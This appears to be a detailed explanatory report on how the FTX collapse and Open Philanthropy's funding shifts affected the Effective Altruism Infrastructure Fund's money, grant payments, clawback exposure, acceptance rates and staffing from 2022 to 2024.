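# The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and the rise and fall of the FTX Future Fund, 2022 to 2024

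## The fund, its backers and the abundant money of 2022

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), formerly the EA Meta Fund, makes small and medium-sized grants to people and groups that build up the effective altruism community. Members of this movement try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Their causes range from extreme poverty and animal welfare to the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. EAIF mostly funds projects that might multiply the work others do directly on those causes, such as student groups, websites that raise money for recommended charities, podcasts, and research into which problems deserve priority. The fund's public page, EA Funds' *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, gives the aim as increasing such projects' "access to talent, capital, and knowledge".

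In 2022 EAIF recommended more in grants than in the previous four years combined. That November FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had set out to give his fortune away, went bankrupt. This also ended the Future Fund, which FTX's charitable foundation had launched only that February to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. By the summer of 2023 EAIF's staff were telling donors that they would have to turn down millions of dollars' worth of good projects. Most of EAIF's money came from a donor other than FTX, so FTX money alone does not explain the fund's growth or its later shortage.

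### What EAIF paid for, and who decided

The fund's payout report, *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022), listed 68 grants worth $2,445,941, an average of about $36,000. The largest, $300,000, went to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, for its 2022 programme. Cambridge Effective Altruism received $200,000 for an office, paid discussion leaders and full-time staff. Buck Shlegeris, one of the two people who evaluated that request, was impressed that the group had set up AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on the risks of highly capable AI. Gi Effektivt, a Norwegian website through which people donate to global development charities, got $270,500, more than it had asked for. The smallest grant, $750, went to Chicago Rationality, a local group.

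Around five part-time fund managers make these decisions at any one time, and most have day jobs in the fields they fund. Usually one of them investigates an application, and the permanent and guest managers vote on it. Assistant managers may investigate and recommend a decision but have no vote. Managers with a conflict of interest step back from the decision. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) disclosed that Michael Aird gathered information on a 2021 application from the forecasting site Metaculus but did not vote, because he was running a tournament with the site. Max Daniel chaired the fund from mid-2021.

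### The organisations around it

EA Funds, the organisation that runs EAIF, had three other funds in 2022: one for animal welfare, one for global health, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mostly paid for work on AI and other catastrophic risks. Despite its name, the LTFF had no direct tie to the Future Fund. EA Funds began in 2017 within the Centre for Effective Altruism, a community-building organisation. It spun out in 2020 but remained a project of Effective Ventures (EV) rather than becoming a separate legal entity. EV was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that held the money and paid the grants, so donations to EAIF were legally donations to one of those charities.

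EV housed a good part of the movement, including the careers service 80,000 Hours and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2023) puts the two charities' combined income at £138.4 million, up from £43.5 million a year earlier. It lists individual donors and Open Philanthropy as the main sources, and the FTX Foundation as one of the larger funders.

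Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large grantmaker that had its own programme for growing the effective altruism community. It had close ties to EAIF. Claire Zabel, who ran that programme, sat on the British charity's board and met regularly with Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds. Max Daniel joined her team in November 2022 while still chairing EAIF. Open Philanthropy also eventually paid EA Funds' entire operating budget.

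Nick Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, and the philosopher William MacAskill, a member of its team, were also trustees of the British charity. In all, three of the six people who served as trustees in the year to June 2022 had a role at one of the two funders.

The funders seem to have influenced EAIF's grants indirectly rather than picking them. In a later update on the relationship, EA Funds said that Open Philanthropy's money came with minimal restrictions and that, apart from a few employees such as Daniel, Open Philanthropy had a limited view into the fund's work. Parikh recalled several conversations with fund managers who thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either he or the responsible grantmaker there thought necessary.

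### The Future Fund's boom

Ambitions were already high before the Future Fund opened. In late 2021, the requests that EAIF's managers passed to private funders included $55,000 for somebody to spend three months identifying a new "megaproject" for the movement to launch, and $13,530 to improve a cryptocurrency trading bot. Daniel and colleagues noted that the bot applicant might go on to raise significant money for the movement at a firm like Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading company.

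Bankman-Fried, who had also founded FTX, supplied most of the FTX Foundation's money. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the FTX Future Fund's staff said they planned to distribute at least $100 million in the first year and thought they could in principle give out up to $1 billion. The $100 million is about nine times what EAIF recommended in 2022. The staff mainly wanted to find projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and to test quick ways of giving money out.

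The Future Fund's open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants. Through a regranting program, the staff also gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. They screened the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The staff chose other grants themselves. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, counted 262 grants and investments after four months, worth about $132 million. Regrantors accounted for some $31 million of this, the open call for $26 million and the staff's own picks for $73 million. Projects classed under "Effective Altruism", the category closest to EAIF's work, received $34 million in 61 grants, three times what EAIF recommended in the whole year.

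Later totals differ in what they include. Fortune (2022) reported $160 million in grants as of 1 September. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), from the cryptocurrency news service ChainCatcher, attributed the same $160 million to the staff alone and added more than $50 million from regrantors. The June update gives some support to the smaller total, since the $132 million it reported, including regrants, and the roughly $25 million that the staff then expected to commit soon add up to $157 million. But regrantors had over $100 million set aside for them and several months left to use it, so $50 million from them by September is quite believable. It remains unclear which total is right. Both count commitments, and less cash than that had gone out because some grants were paid in instalments over several years.

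Some projects received money from both funders. Charity Entrepreneurship received $300,000 from EAIF, and in August 2022 the Future Fund's website also listed a $470,000 grant to it. A commenter under the launch announcement later asked why the entry had disappeared. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute received $1,700 from EAIF to review the movement's online encyclopaedia, and $200,000 from a Future Fund regrantor to develop a programming language for making estimates. Both funders also paid individuals to retrain or change careers.

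Most of the Future Fund's $132 million went into grants of a size that EAIF hardly ever made. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more made up $109 million of the total. But 119 of the Future Fund's 262 grants were for less than $50,000, so a student organiser or independent researcher who wanted $20,000 in the spring of 2022 had an alternative to EAIF.

### Whose money EAIF was spending

EAIF's growth began before the Future Fund existed. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the managers had about $2.3 million and guessed that they could make $3 million to $6 million of valuable grants that year. The three payout reports for 2021 add up to $5.4 million, near the top of that range and more than two and a half times the total for 2020. The next payout report, *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023), lists $11,265,585 in recommended grants for 2022, or about $940,000 a month, up from $611,000 a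 month in the last four months of 2021. The fund therefore roughly doubled its grantmaking in 2022, after growing even faster in 2021.

EA Funds has also published a higher figure. Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager who posts as Linch (2023), wrote in a fundraising appeal with Parikh that EAIF paid out $13 million in 2022. Neither document explains the difference. Timing may account for much of it, since the fund approved $2.4 million in the last four months of 2021 and some of that could have been paid out in 2022. The appeal's figures are also rough. Its amounts for the four funds add up to $36.2 million, but it gives the total as about $35 million. The $11.3 million figure is better for comparison with 2021 because the earlier payout reports also count grants when the managers approved them.

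Donations to EAIF from ordinary donors fell from $1.7 million in the first eleven months of 2020 to $1.4 million in the same months of 2021, so they did not pay for the growth to record grantmaking. Daniel and colleagues wrote that the fund had "functionally spent down" its money by November 2021. They expected a shortfall of more than $3 million a year and thought perhaps only large donors could fill it.

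Open Philanthropy provided most of the money. It had by then awarded EAIF a first grant of $500,000, which Zabel investigated, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*. With this grant in place, the managers decided that by default they would not fund organisations that already had Open Philanthropy grants and planned to seek renewals, so as to avoid paying for the same thing twice. A much larger award followed in February 2022. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* (2022) describes it as two grants totalling $7,783,000 over two years, for EAIF and LTFF together. Open Philanthropy also recorded a later award of $4,929,000 for EAIF alone.

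According to Linch, Open Philanthropy supplied 84% of EAIF's funding in 2022, compared with 40% of LTFF's. Linch did not say what total the percentage was based on. If it was the $11.3 million of recommended grants, Open Philanthropy's share was about $9.5 million. That is more than the entire February award, which had to cover two funds for two years, so much of the later $4.9 million would also have to count toward 2022. If the total was income received, and income was lower than spending, the share could be smaller. The amount is therefore uncertain, but Open Philanthropy was almost certainly the main backer.

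There is no known record of FTX money going directly to EAIF. The two EV charities received $26,786,503 from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023), which does not name EAIF as a recipient. Other EV projects could account for most of that. The Future Fund's June update lists $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, $5 million for the Atlas Fellowship and $1 million for Non-trivial Pursuits, all EV projects at the time, though some of the money may not have passed through EV's accounts.

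The 84% share also suggests that any FTX contribution was modest. It leaves 16% for everyone else, or about $1.8 million if the total was $11.3 million. Individual donors had given $1.4 million in eleven months of 2021, so even if their giving only held steady, they would have covered most of that remainder.

In 2022, EAIF had more money of its own, thanks to Open Philanthropy, and its applicants had more places to seek funding, largely thanks to the Future Fund. These two kinds of abundance are easy to confuse, partly because Open Philanthropy made its two-year award in the same month that the Future Fund launched.

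More money in a fund's own account and more money among other funders can affect its decisions differently. A fund with more money can go further down its list of applications. When other funders have more, a good project that the fund rejects has a fair chance of getting money elsewhere, so the fund's own grants make less difference and its managers have some reason to be choosier. EAIF's managers reasoned similarly in 2021, writing that they might raise their threshold if "more funders are entering the space". Losing an outside funder doesn't directly reduce EAIF's balance, but rejected applicants have one fewer place to apply, and people who had counted on the other funder may turn to EAIF.

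## The November 2022 collapse and the delay in paying grants

FTX's customers rushed to withdraw $6 billion in 72 hours, according to the German broadcaster DW, and Bankman-Fried could not raise enough money to keep the exchange running. On 11 November 2022, FTX, Alameda Research and about 130 related companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it settles its debts. Axios' *FTX starts bankruptcy proceedings and Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO* (2022) reports that Bankman-Fried resigned the same day. His successor, John Ray III, had overseen the liquidation of the energy company Enron.

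The Future Fund's staff had already resigned on Thursday 10 November, according to Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their statement that they could no longer process grants and that the Future Fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Even grantees who had been spending its money for months could still be waiting for later instalments.

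Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts as Molly, explained the legal position in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). Grantees with a binding agreement might count as unsecured creditors and could file a claim for the unpaid money, but it was far from clear that anything would be left for them. Grantees who had already been paid faced a possible clawback, a legal demand from the bankruptcy estate to return the money so that FTX's creditors could share it.

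The estate had two main ways to recover payments. A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which in this case began around mid-August 2022, and is meant to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors first. A fraudulent conveyance claim covers transfers made in the two years before the filing, or longer under some state laws. Despite the name, it doesn't require the recipient to have done anything wrong. The estate can win by showing that the company moved assets to keep them from creditors, or that it was insolvent and got too little in return.

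Molly thought the estate would probably ask anyone it had paid in the last 90 days to return all or part of the money. A commenter replied that lawyers had told them preference claims were "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees. Both could be right, since a demand letter costs so little that the estate might send one even if its legal case is weak.

### The delay at EAIF

Effective Ventures (EV) held EAIF's money and had taken millions of dollars from FTX. This exposed EAIF to the collapse, even though it relied mainly on Open Philanthropy for funding.

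EV's British charity filed a serious incident report with the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, on 19 November. At the time, the charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, according to the commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The trustees set this money aside and asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", which protects people who handle property they suspect came from crime. They also excluded the two trustees with FTX ties, Beckstead and MacAskill, from decisions about the bankruptcy. The regulator opened a formal inquiry on 19 December.

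On 6 December a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked why EAIF seemed to have paused its grantmaking and its payments on approved grants. The user had heard from one person that applicants had received an email confirming a pause, and from another that some grantees' payments were on hold.

High Impact Engineers gave the most detailed account of the delay. EAIF had approved its grant in September. About three weeks before the forum discussion, which would be mid-November, the group received a message that EV had paused grantmaking and payments. The week before the discussion, EV confirmed that it would continue processing the grant, and the group signed an agreement. The group then heard that the finance team still hadn't sent the money.

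Parikh replied on behalf of EA Funds that it was still making payments and decisions, but more slowly than usual, especially for large grants. He said most grantees had been told about this, and he invited anyone who needed a decision within two weeks to email him.

These accounts are consistent if EV stopped payments in mid-November and had resumed them at a slower pace by early December. High Impact Engineers' grant stalled for about two weeks and was still unpaid after three. Another forum user wrote that a funding problem with EV had already been resolved. It is less clear whether the halt covered every EAIF grant, or when payments returned to normal speed.

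Parikh replied without giving a reason for the delay, but the most likely one is caution at EV. Within days of the bankruptcy, High Impact Engineers received a message about a pause at EV, which held up a grant that EAIF's managers had approved two months earlier. A shortage of money in EAIF's account would not explain why EV went ahead with the same grant two weeks later. EV's administration may have made the delay worse. The Charity Commission found that the British charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022 and had not kept to its financial policies as its income grew.

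### An outsider's worst case

Besides slow payments, some donors worried that FTX's creditors might end up with money given to EA Funds. In December a forum commenter named Jason set out how this could happen. Jason had no inside knowledge, had done little more than read the text of the bankruptcy code, and called the argument a worst case. The argument has four steps, and donors to EAIF would lose money only if all four held.

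First, Jason assumed that FTX and Alameda had always been insolvent. If so, the estate could try to reclaim every dollar they had given since late 2018, using state laws for gifts too old for the federal two-year limit. Gifts are vulnerable to such claims because the giver gets nothing of financial value in return. One forum user suggested that a donor company might have gained a better reputation, but reputation is hard to turn into money for creditors.

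The second step was that EV would have no good defence. Under the *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998*, a US bankruptcy estate generally cannot reclaim a gift to charity of up to 15% of the giver's gross annual income on the ground that the giver got too little in return. But this exemption covers only a contribution "made by a natural person", so it did not protect gifts from FTX, which was a company. This is the firmest part of the argument, though EV might have had other defences. For instance, the estate would have to show that the entity that paid a grant was insolvent at the time, and FTX's charitable arm might not have been.

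Third, the claims would have to exceed the assets EV was free to use. In *CEA "serious incident report"?* (2022), a forum discussion of the report to the regulator, Jason counted more than $30 million from the Future Fund to EV's projects, against total assets of about $44 million in the latest public accounts. On those figures, EV would run short if more than about $14 million of its assets belonged to EA Funds or carried donor restrictions. That was quite possible, but the accounts were old, and the two charities' income in the year to June 2022 was more than three times $44 million. Income isn't the same as assets, and donors may have restricted much of it, but the $44 million figure was probably far too low by the time FTX failed.

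The last step matters most for EAIF. In many places, the law protects money given for a specific purpose from a charity's general creditors, so EA Funds' balances might have been safe even if EV had gone bankrupt. Jason worried that EV had not set up these restrictions properly. Some Catholic dioceses had made this mistake before their bankruptcies, and Detroit had failed to protect the donated art in its museum from the city's creditors. Jason had no evidence that EV had done the same, but assumed the worst because EV had not said otherwise.

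Jason argued that even a small legal risk was enough reason not to give through EV that month, because donors could give to a similar fund or wait and lose little or nothing. A rescue by a large funder wouldn't change this much, since donations made beforehand might only increase what the funder had to pay. The question was pressing because EA Funds usually took in several million dollars in December. Jason suggested that another organisation could hold new donations and pay them out on the fund managers' recommendations.

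Others on the forum thought this went too far. One reader called the warning valuable but "pessimistic and speculative". Another, who had spent about 15 years running charities and sitting on their boards, pointed out that a scandal on this scale would call for a serious incident report even if the charity's finances were healthy. EV may also have been silent for innocent reasons, such as needing lawyers to approve every statement.

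Giving What We Can, an EV project, ran the donation platform for EA Funds. In its *Update on GWWC donation platform* (2022), Luke Freeman then wrote that both EV charities were solvent and would be solvent "even without the funds received from the FTX-related entities". This goes against Jason's third step, without which the fourth hardly matters. But Freeman gave no figures and did not say whether donations to EA Funds were legally separate from EV's other assets. A reader asked whether those donations would still reach their intended recipients if FTX's estate took back everything FTX had given.

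EV could have been solvent and still in serious trouble. A passage in *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"*, a later forum discussion, describes EV as being in "a financial crisis" because it had counted on millions more from FTX in the coming years. Losing that money would have hurt EV's plans and staff without putting EAIF's balance at risk.

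### How the exposure ended

EV settled with the estate a year later. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported in November 2023 that FTX had asked the Delaware court to approve a deal with EV's American charity. The British charity returned a further $4,246,503, according to the Charity Commission. In December EV announced that the two charities had paid a total of $26,786,503, the exact amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

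EV said that all of this money had come either from FTX originally or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported using their gifts for it, which would mean that no EAIF donor paid for the settlement unknowingly.

No court ruled on Jason's argument, and the settlement is only weak evidence about whether it was correct. EV repaid all the money it had received from FTX in 2022, which suggests that its lawyers did not expect fighting the claim to reduce the amount much. EV might also have wanted to return the money for ethical reasons or to end the dispute. Jason was right that EV could lose all of that money, but the settlement amount did not include gifts from earlier years, and both charities survived. The regulator concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the British charity's assets.

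EV also announced that it would turn its projects into independent legal entities over the next year or two, partly because the collapse had shown the disadvantages of keeping so many of them in one organization. Other recipients of FTX grants waited longer to know whether the estate would sue them. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* (2025) explains that the estate's deadline for new clawback suits passed in November 2024. The deadline did not protect recipients whom the estate had already sued or who had agreed to extend it.

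### Open Philanthropy's pause and its new bar

Open Philanthropy had no investments in FTX, but in November its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, responded to the collapse by announcing a pause on most new commitments to longtermist grants, which aim to improve humanity's long-term future. The pause covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, the last of these being closest to EAIF's work. Open Philanthropy would still honour existing commitments, so the pause alone should not have affected the two-year award it had made to EAIF and LTFF that February.

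Open Philanthropy paused because it did not yet know how far to raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it would still make a grant. With FTX gone, many more projects would ask it for money. Its own capital had also shrunk over the previous year, partly because Meta shares had fallen, and the number of projects worth considering was growing anyway. Karnofsky expected to raise the bar for all of these reasons, so FTX's collapse explains only part of the increase.

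Within days, Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people hurt by the Future Fund's failure. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* listed grantees who had never received some or all of their promised money, and those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Anyone else whose funding the collapse had disrupted could also apply. The form was short and, according to one applicant, the instructions were to attach old Future Fund proposals rather than write new ones.

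The staff planned to judge applications by their usual standard, with some allowance for the value of stability, and warned that a sizeable fraction might fail, so applicants could not count on the call to replace their FTX grants. They also turned down a suggestion to guarantee grantees against clawbacks. One commenter thought such a guarantee could backfire, because an estate has more reason to sue a small grantee when a rich funder will pay.

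Parikh pointed EAIF's applicants to this programme in December, so some of them went from a fund that was paying slowly to one that was still postponing most of its decisions.

The pause ended around the turn of the year, after some seven weeks. Karnofsky announced this on 30 January 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) and explained how Open Philanthropy had chosen its new bar for funding. Staff first ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-linked funders had made, using rough estimates of impact and a good deal of intuition. They sometimes split a grant into parts, since the first $1 million might do a project much more good than the second.

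Karnofsky then estimated how much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend each year, based on using up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, a funder that spends 8% of its starting capital annually runs out in about 20 years, and one that spends 5.5% lasts about 50. The calculation also assumed that longtermist work would get 30% to 50% of all Open Philanthropy's money.

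Staff then divided the ranked grants into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Tier 5 grants could also get money under certain conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate. By dollar value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking over the 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have qualified under the new rules.

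Karnofsky wrote that, in theory, a funder should estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant and fund any that beat the worst grant it would otherwise ever make. He had seen several attempts at this but did not trust any of them enough to depart from his more informal method. The new bar was therefore mostly a judgement about what budget was sustainable, which staff then translated into examples of grants that would and would not qualify.

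Despite the higher bar, Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist funding to stay flat or rise in the coming years, because so many good projects now lacked other funders. He encouraged people to keep applying and said that strong applicants often underestimated their chances. But he defined the bar by comparison with particular past grants and did not publish the ranking, so applicants couldn't easily tell where they stood. One commenter involved with Charity Entrepreneurship wrote that this made them more hesitant to start organisations that would need Open Philanthropy's longtermist money.

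## Applications, staff time and the higher funding bar

The published figures contain little evidence that EAIF became stricter because many Future Fund grantees applied to it, although those with smaller grants had good reason to do so after the Future Fund failed.

### Applications before and after the collapse

Barnes and Zhang counted 595 applications in 2022, about 50 a month, and 280 between 1 January and 5 June 2023, about 54 a month. That is about 25 more applications over five months than at the 2022 rate. The increase is far smaller than the Future Fund's 262 grants or the more than 1,600 applicants its open call had turned away.

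These totals could still hide a larger inflow of former Future Fund grantees. EAIF's payout reports don't give the number of applicants who had lost FTX money. If the scandal put off some of the fund's usual applicants, former grantees could have replaced them without changing the total much. The 2022 count also includes the seven weeks after the collapse, so a rush of applications in those weeks would make the increase in 2023 look smaller than it was. Even if applications had doubled in those weeks, though, the rate before the collapse would have been about 44 a month, and the 2023 rate would still be only about a quarter higher.

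The total amount that applicants requested per month roughly halved after the collapse. They asked for $77.8 million in 2022, an average of about $131,000 each, and $17.1 million in the first five months of 2023, an average of about $61,000. A few huge requests may have inflated the 2022 average, but EAIF did not publish medians. If ten applicants had asked for $3 million each, for example, the average for the rest would have been about $82,000. Applicants may also have asked for more in 2022 because money seemed plentiful.

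In their August 2023 fundraising appeal, Linch and Parikh gave a much higher figure of about 1,000 applications a year each for EAIF and LTFF. At the pace of early 2023, EAIF would have received about 650 that year. The figure was probably a loose guess for EAIF, but it is closer for LTFF, which received 878 applications in the year to March 2023.

Applications then seem to have fallen. EAIF's next payout report, *March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), gives a figure of 266 for the nine and a half months from mid-June 2023, or 28 a month. The report uses this figure only to calculate an acceptance rate, so it may leave out applications that were still under review. But the fund would have had to leave out almost as many applications as it counted for the true monthly rate to match that of early 2023.

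The best testimony for a surge in applications comes from LTFF. Its outgoing chair, Asya Bergal, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that FTX's collapse brought in more applications, and that it made each decision harder and raised the stakes because less money was available elsewhere. But she gave no separate counts for the months before and after the collapse, and LTFF had been growing fast for other reasons. It received only 211 applications in 2020. Bergal later replaced its three rounds a year with an always-open application form, and she considered herself mainly responsible for the growth that followed.

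LTFF was a more natural place than EAIF for former Future Fund grantees to apply, since LTFF and the Future Fund both focused mainly on humanity's long-term prospects. Bergal's account is therefore believable for LTFF, but we can't infer much about EAIF from it.

### How EAIF judged projects against its bar

Linch (2023) told donors in *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* that as EAIF's budget grows, its funding bar falls and it can support projects that do less good per dollar. The bar can rise even if the budget stays the same, if more good projects apply.

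EAIF's managers sometimes explicitly estimated a grant's value per dollar. In early 2023 they gave $21,800 to The Life You Can Save, a charity that encourages people to donate to other charities, to print and distribute about 4,000 copies of a book in Australia. Based on the charity's record, they estimated that this could bring about $350,000 in donations to the charities it recommends, or $16 for each dollar of the grant. They guessed that those charities did a quarter to a third as much good per dollar as the ones recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. On the more cautious figure, the grant was worth about four times as much as the same donation to GiveWell's charities. Some of the managers later decided that they had underestimated how much of the $350,000 people would have donated anyway, but still thought the grant worthwhile.

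The managers also compare projects with the next best use of the money. The organizers of a three-day conference in Sweden asked for $9,218, or $92 per attendee. The managers thought this would be a better use of money than an extra donation to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs much more expensive conferences, even if the Swedish one was lower quality. They also thought extra money for EAIF was probably not much more valuable than extra money for the Centre, so they decided the conference met the funding bar.

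Many applications don't allow even rough calculations like these, and much depends on the managers' judgement. After the first grant round of 2021, Max Daniel wrote in EA Funds' report that his biggest uncertainty in many decisions was where the "minimum absolute bar" should be. The fund made 26 grants in that round, but he could imagine one reasonable strategy that would have led to a few more and another that would have led to fewer than five.

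### What the acceptance rates show

An acceptance rate is only a rough guide to the bar, because it also depends on who applies. If 60 of 100 applications clear the bar and 50 weak ones then arrive, the acceptance rate drops from 60% to 40% although the bar has not moved. In late 2021, Daniel and colleagues reported an unusually high rate and attributed it mostly to a large share of applications from university groups, which tended to do well.

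Desk rejections, the quick refusals of applications that are out of scope or clearly below the bar, also complicate the comparison. The table gives the rates with and without desk rejections where EAIF published enough data. It leaves out the 34 applications that were still under review in June 2023.

| Period | Excluding desk rejections | Including desk rejections |
|---|---|---|
| First round of 2021 | 45% (26 of 58) | 33% (26 of 79) |
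| May to August 2021 | 71% | not published |
| September to December 2021 | 78.5% | not published |
| January to April 2022 | just under 71% | not published |
| All of 2022 | 51% (264 of 518) | 44% (264 of 595) |
| 1 January to 5 June 2023 | 43% (83 of 194) | 34% (83 of 246) |
| 16 June 2023 to 31 March 2024 | 28% (49 of 173) | 18% (49 of 266) |

The first-round total of 79 comes from a forum comment, *The EA Infrastructure Fund also has $1.2–$4 million in room for more*, which reported 25 grants, one fewer than the final report. On that count, the rate was 43%.

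The drop in the acceptance rate from 51% to 43% after the collapse is uncertain because 34 applications from early 2023 were still outstanding. The early 2023 rate would be 51%, the same as in 2022, if EAIF funded all of them, and 36% if it funded none. The share of requested money that EAIF recommended granting barely changed. It was 14% in 2022 and 12% in early 2023, or about 14% excluding the outstanding applications, assuming each asked for the average amount. Most of the fall in EAIF's grantmaking between the two periods therefore matches a fall in the amount requested. This is weak evidence that the funding bar stayed the same, though, because large, unrealistic requests could have lowered the 2022 percentage.

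The later drop to 28% is much larger, and pending applications are unlikely to explain it. Desk rejections also rose, from 13% of applications in 2022 to 35% in the last period. Either a higher bar or a narrower scope would have this effect. With a higher bar, some applications that once deserved a full evaluation would now clearly fall short. As for scope, EAIF announced a tentative plan in December 2023 to concentrate on "principles-first" effective altruism, with more money for research into which causes deserve priority and for communities that do not favour one cause, and less for building the movement around a single cause. Some projects that EAIF would have considered in 2022 now fell outside its remit, however good they were.

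### Whether the fall began before the collapse

The rates for 2021 and early 2022 were calculated slightly differently from the later ones. Daniel and colleagues explained in a footnote that they had estimated the 78.5% from a sample that largely overlapped with the grants in their report. They left out desk rejections, withdrawn applications and projects that other funders had paid for, which together made up less than 20% of applications. If that was also true in 2022, at least 476 applications would remain, and EAIF's 264 grants would give a rate of at most 55%. The difference in method therefore explains no more than a few percentage points of the gap between 71% and 51%.

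A bigger problem is that the footnote defines the acceptance rate as grants made divided by applications rejected, where one would expect applications evaluated. If the footnote is taken literally, 78.5% would mean 785 grants for every 1,000 rejections, or 44% of applications evaluated. The 71% for early 2022 would become about 42%.

This is probably a slip. When Daniel and colleagues reported the 71% for mid-2021, they said it seemed high at first glance and asked the director of EA Funds to quickly check their decisions. They probably would not have worried about being too generous if they had rejected more applications than they funded. The literal reading is still possible, though, because it would put the rates for later in 2021 very close to the 45% for the first round.

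On the ordinary reading, the share of applications funded must have begun to fall before FTX failed. If EAIF had funded 71% of applications from January to October 2022, and applications had arrived evenly, it would have made about 306 grants by the end of October. It made only 264 in the whole year. If the 71% rate held only until April, the rate for the rest of the year would have been about 41%, close to that of early 2023. On the literal reading, the rate rose during 2022 and fell only afterwards.

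The ordinary reading also implies that EAIF evaluated about 22 applications a month in late 2021 and 43 a month in 2022. If applications doubled during the boom, they probably included more weak ones, or at least a smaller share from university groups. This could explain why the acceptance rate fell in a year when the fund had more money than ever.

### What the managers said about the bar

The managers' own statements are better evidence that the bar rose. In their report, which EA Funds planned to publish in October 2023, Barnes and Zhang described grants from 2023 and none from 2022 because the later grants better represented EAIF's bar since the FTX collapse. A fund manager added in the comments that some grants in the public database dated from when the bar was "much lower than it is now".

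One of the fund's managers wrote in a public question session (Barnes, 2024, *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)*) that over the previous three months they had moved towards projects they felt more confident in, mostly because money was short. In November 2024 the managers told donors that the bar was still higher than in earlier years and that they would now be unlikely to fund some of their past grantees' projects. They were quite unsure where to set the bar and thought they might lower it. By then the fund no longer had a significant need for more money, so a shortage of money alone cannot explain why the bar was still high.

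None of these statements quantifies the change. A $52,500 grant from early 2023 gives some idea of how it affected one decision. The grant paid someone for a year to support Effective Altruism Anywhere, an online group for people who may not have a local one. The group was growing fast and had one full-time employee. Barnes, who investigated the application, thought online groups had become more attractive since the FTX collapse. They cost much less than in-person groups, and he expected the savings to outweigh what people lose by not meeting face to face.

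The new conditions also counted against the grant. Barnes was unsure whether expanding the group would clear the higher bar, since the first member of staff had probably done more good than a second would. He was also reluctant to commit a full year of funding when the fund might learn more from shorter experiments. EAIF approved the full year anyway, and the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to cover the person's work on conferences separately. Barnes and Zhang added that the managers made this decision when they expected to be very short of money because of EA Funds' separation from Open Philanthropy. Barnes's caution therefore reflected worries about Open Philanthropy as well as FTX.

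EAIF still made some speculative grants under the higher bar. Between mid-2023 and early 2024, it gave $7,716 to a new YouTube channel for two animated videos. The managers' own estimates left them fairly pessimistic that the videos would be worth the cost, but they wanted to find out whether they were wrong. They also gave $23,000 towards an office in Amsterdam, about 40% of its yearly cost. Valuing each hour of work there at €50, they estimated that the office would produce about €30,000 in benefits. This was more than EAIF's share of the cost but only about half of the total, so the case for the office rested partly on people meeting there and later doing something useful together. The managers had not yet seen any clear successes from such meetings.

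### Staff time and slow decisions

EAIF was short of staff well before the collapse. In 2021 its managers made their payout reports less detailed because writing them took time away from evaluating grants. After the report for late 2021, they stopped publishing the reports for about two years, again for lack of capacity. EA Funds set up a public database of grants instead.

The managers' day jobs left them little time for the funds. Bergal wrote that LTFF's managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on it, and that Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. EAIF had five part-time managers in the summer of 2023. The number fell to three when Open Philanthropy and EA Funds separated, and by the end of the year only Barnes, who worked part-time, and Parikh, the acting chair, were left. Harri Besceli, who joined the team afterwards, confirmed that they were still the only two people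 working at EAIF in February 2024. By the end of March, Linch had become EA Funds' second full-time employee, but he mainly handled communications for EAIF.

Barnes wrote in early 2024 that he would be surprised if EAIF had used more staff time than a quarter of a full-time post, or about 10 hours a week, over the previous three months. At 28 applications a month, that is roughly an hour and a half for each one, even if the managers had spent no time on strategy or fundraising.

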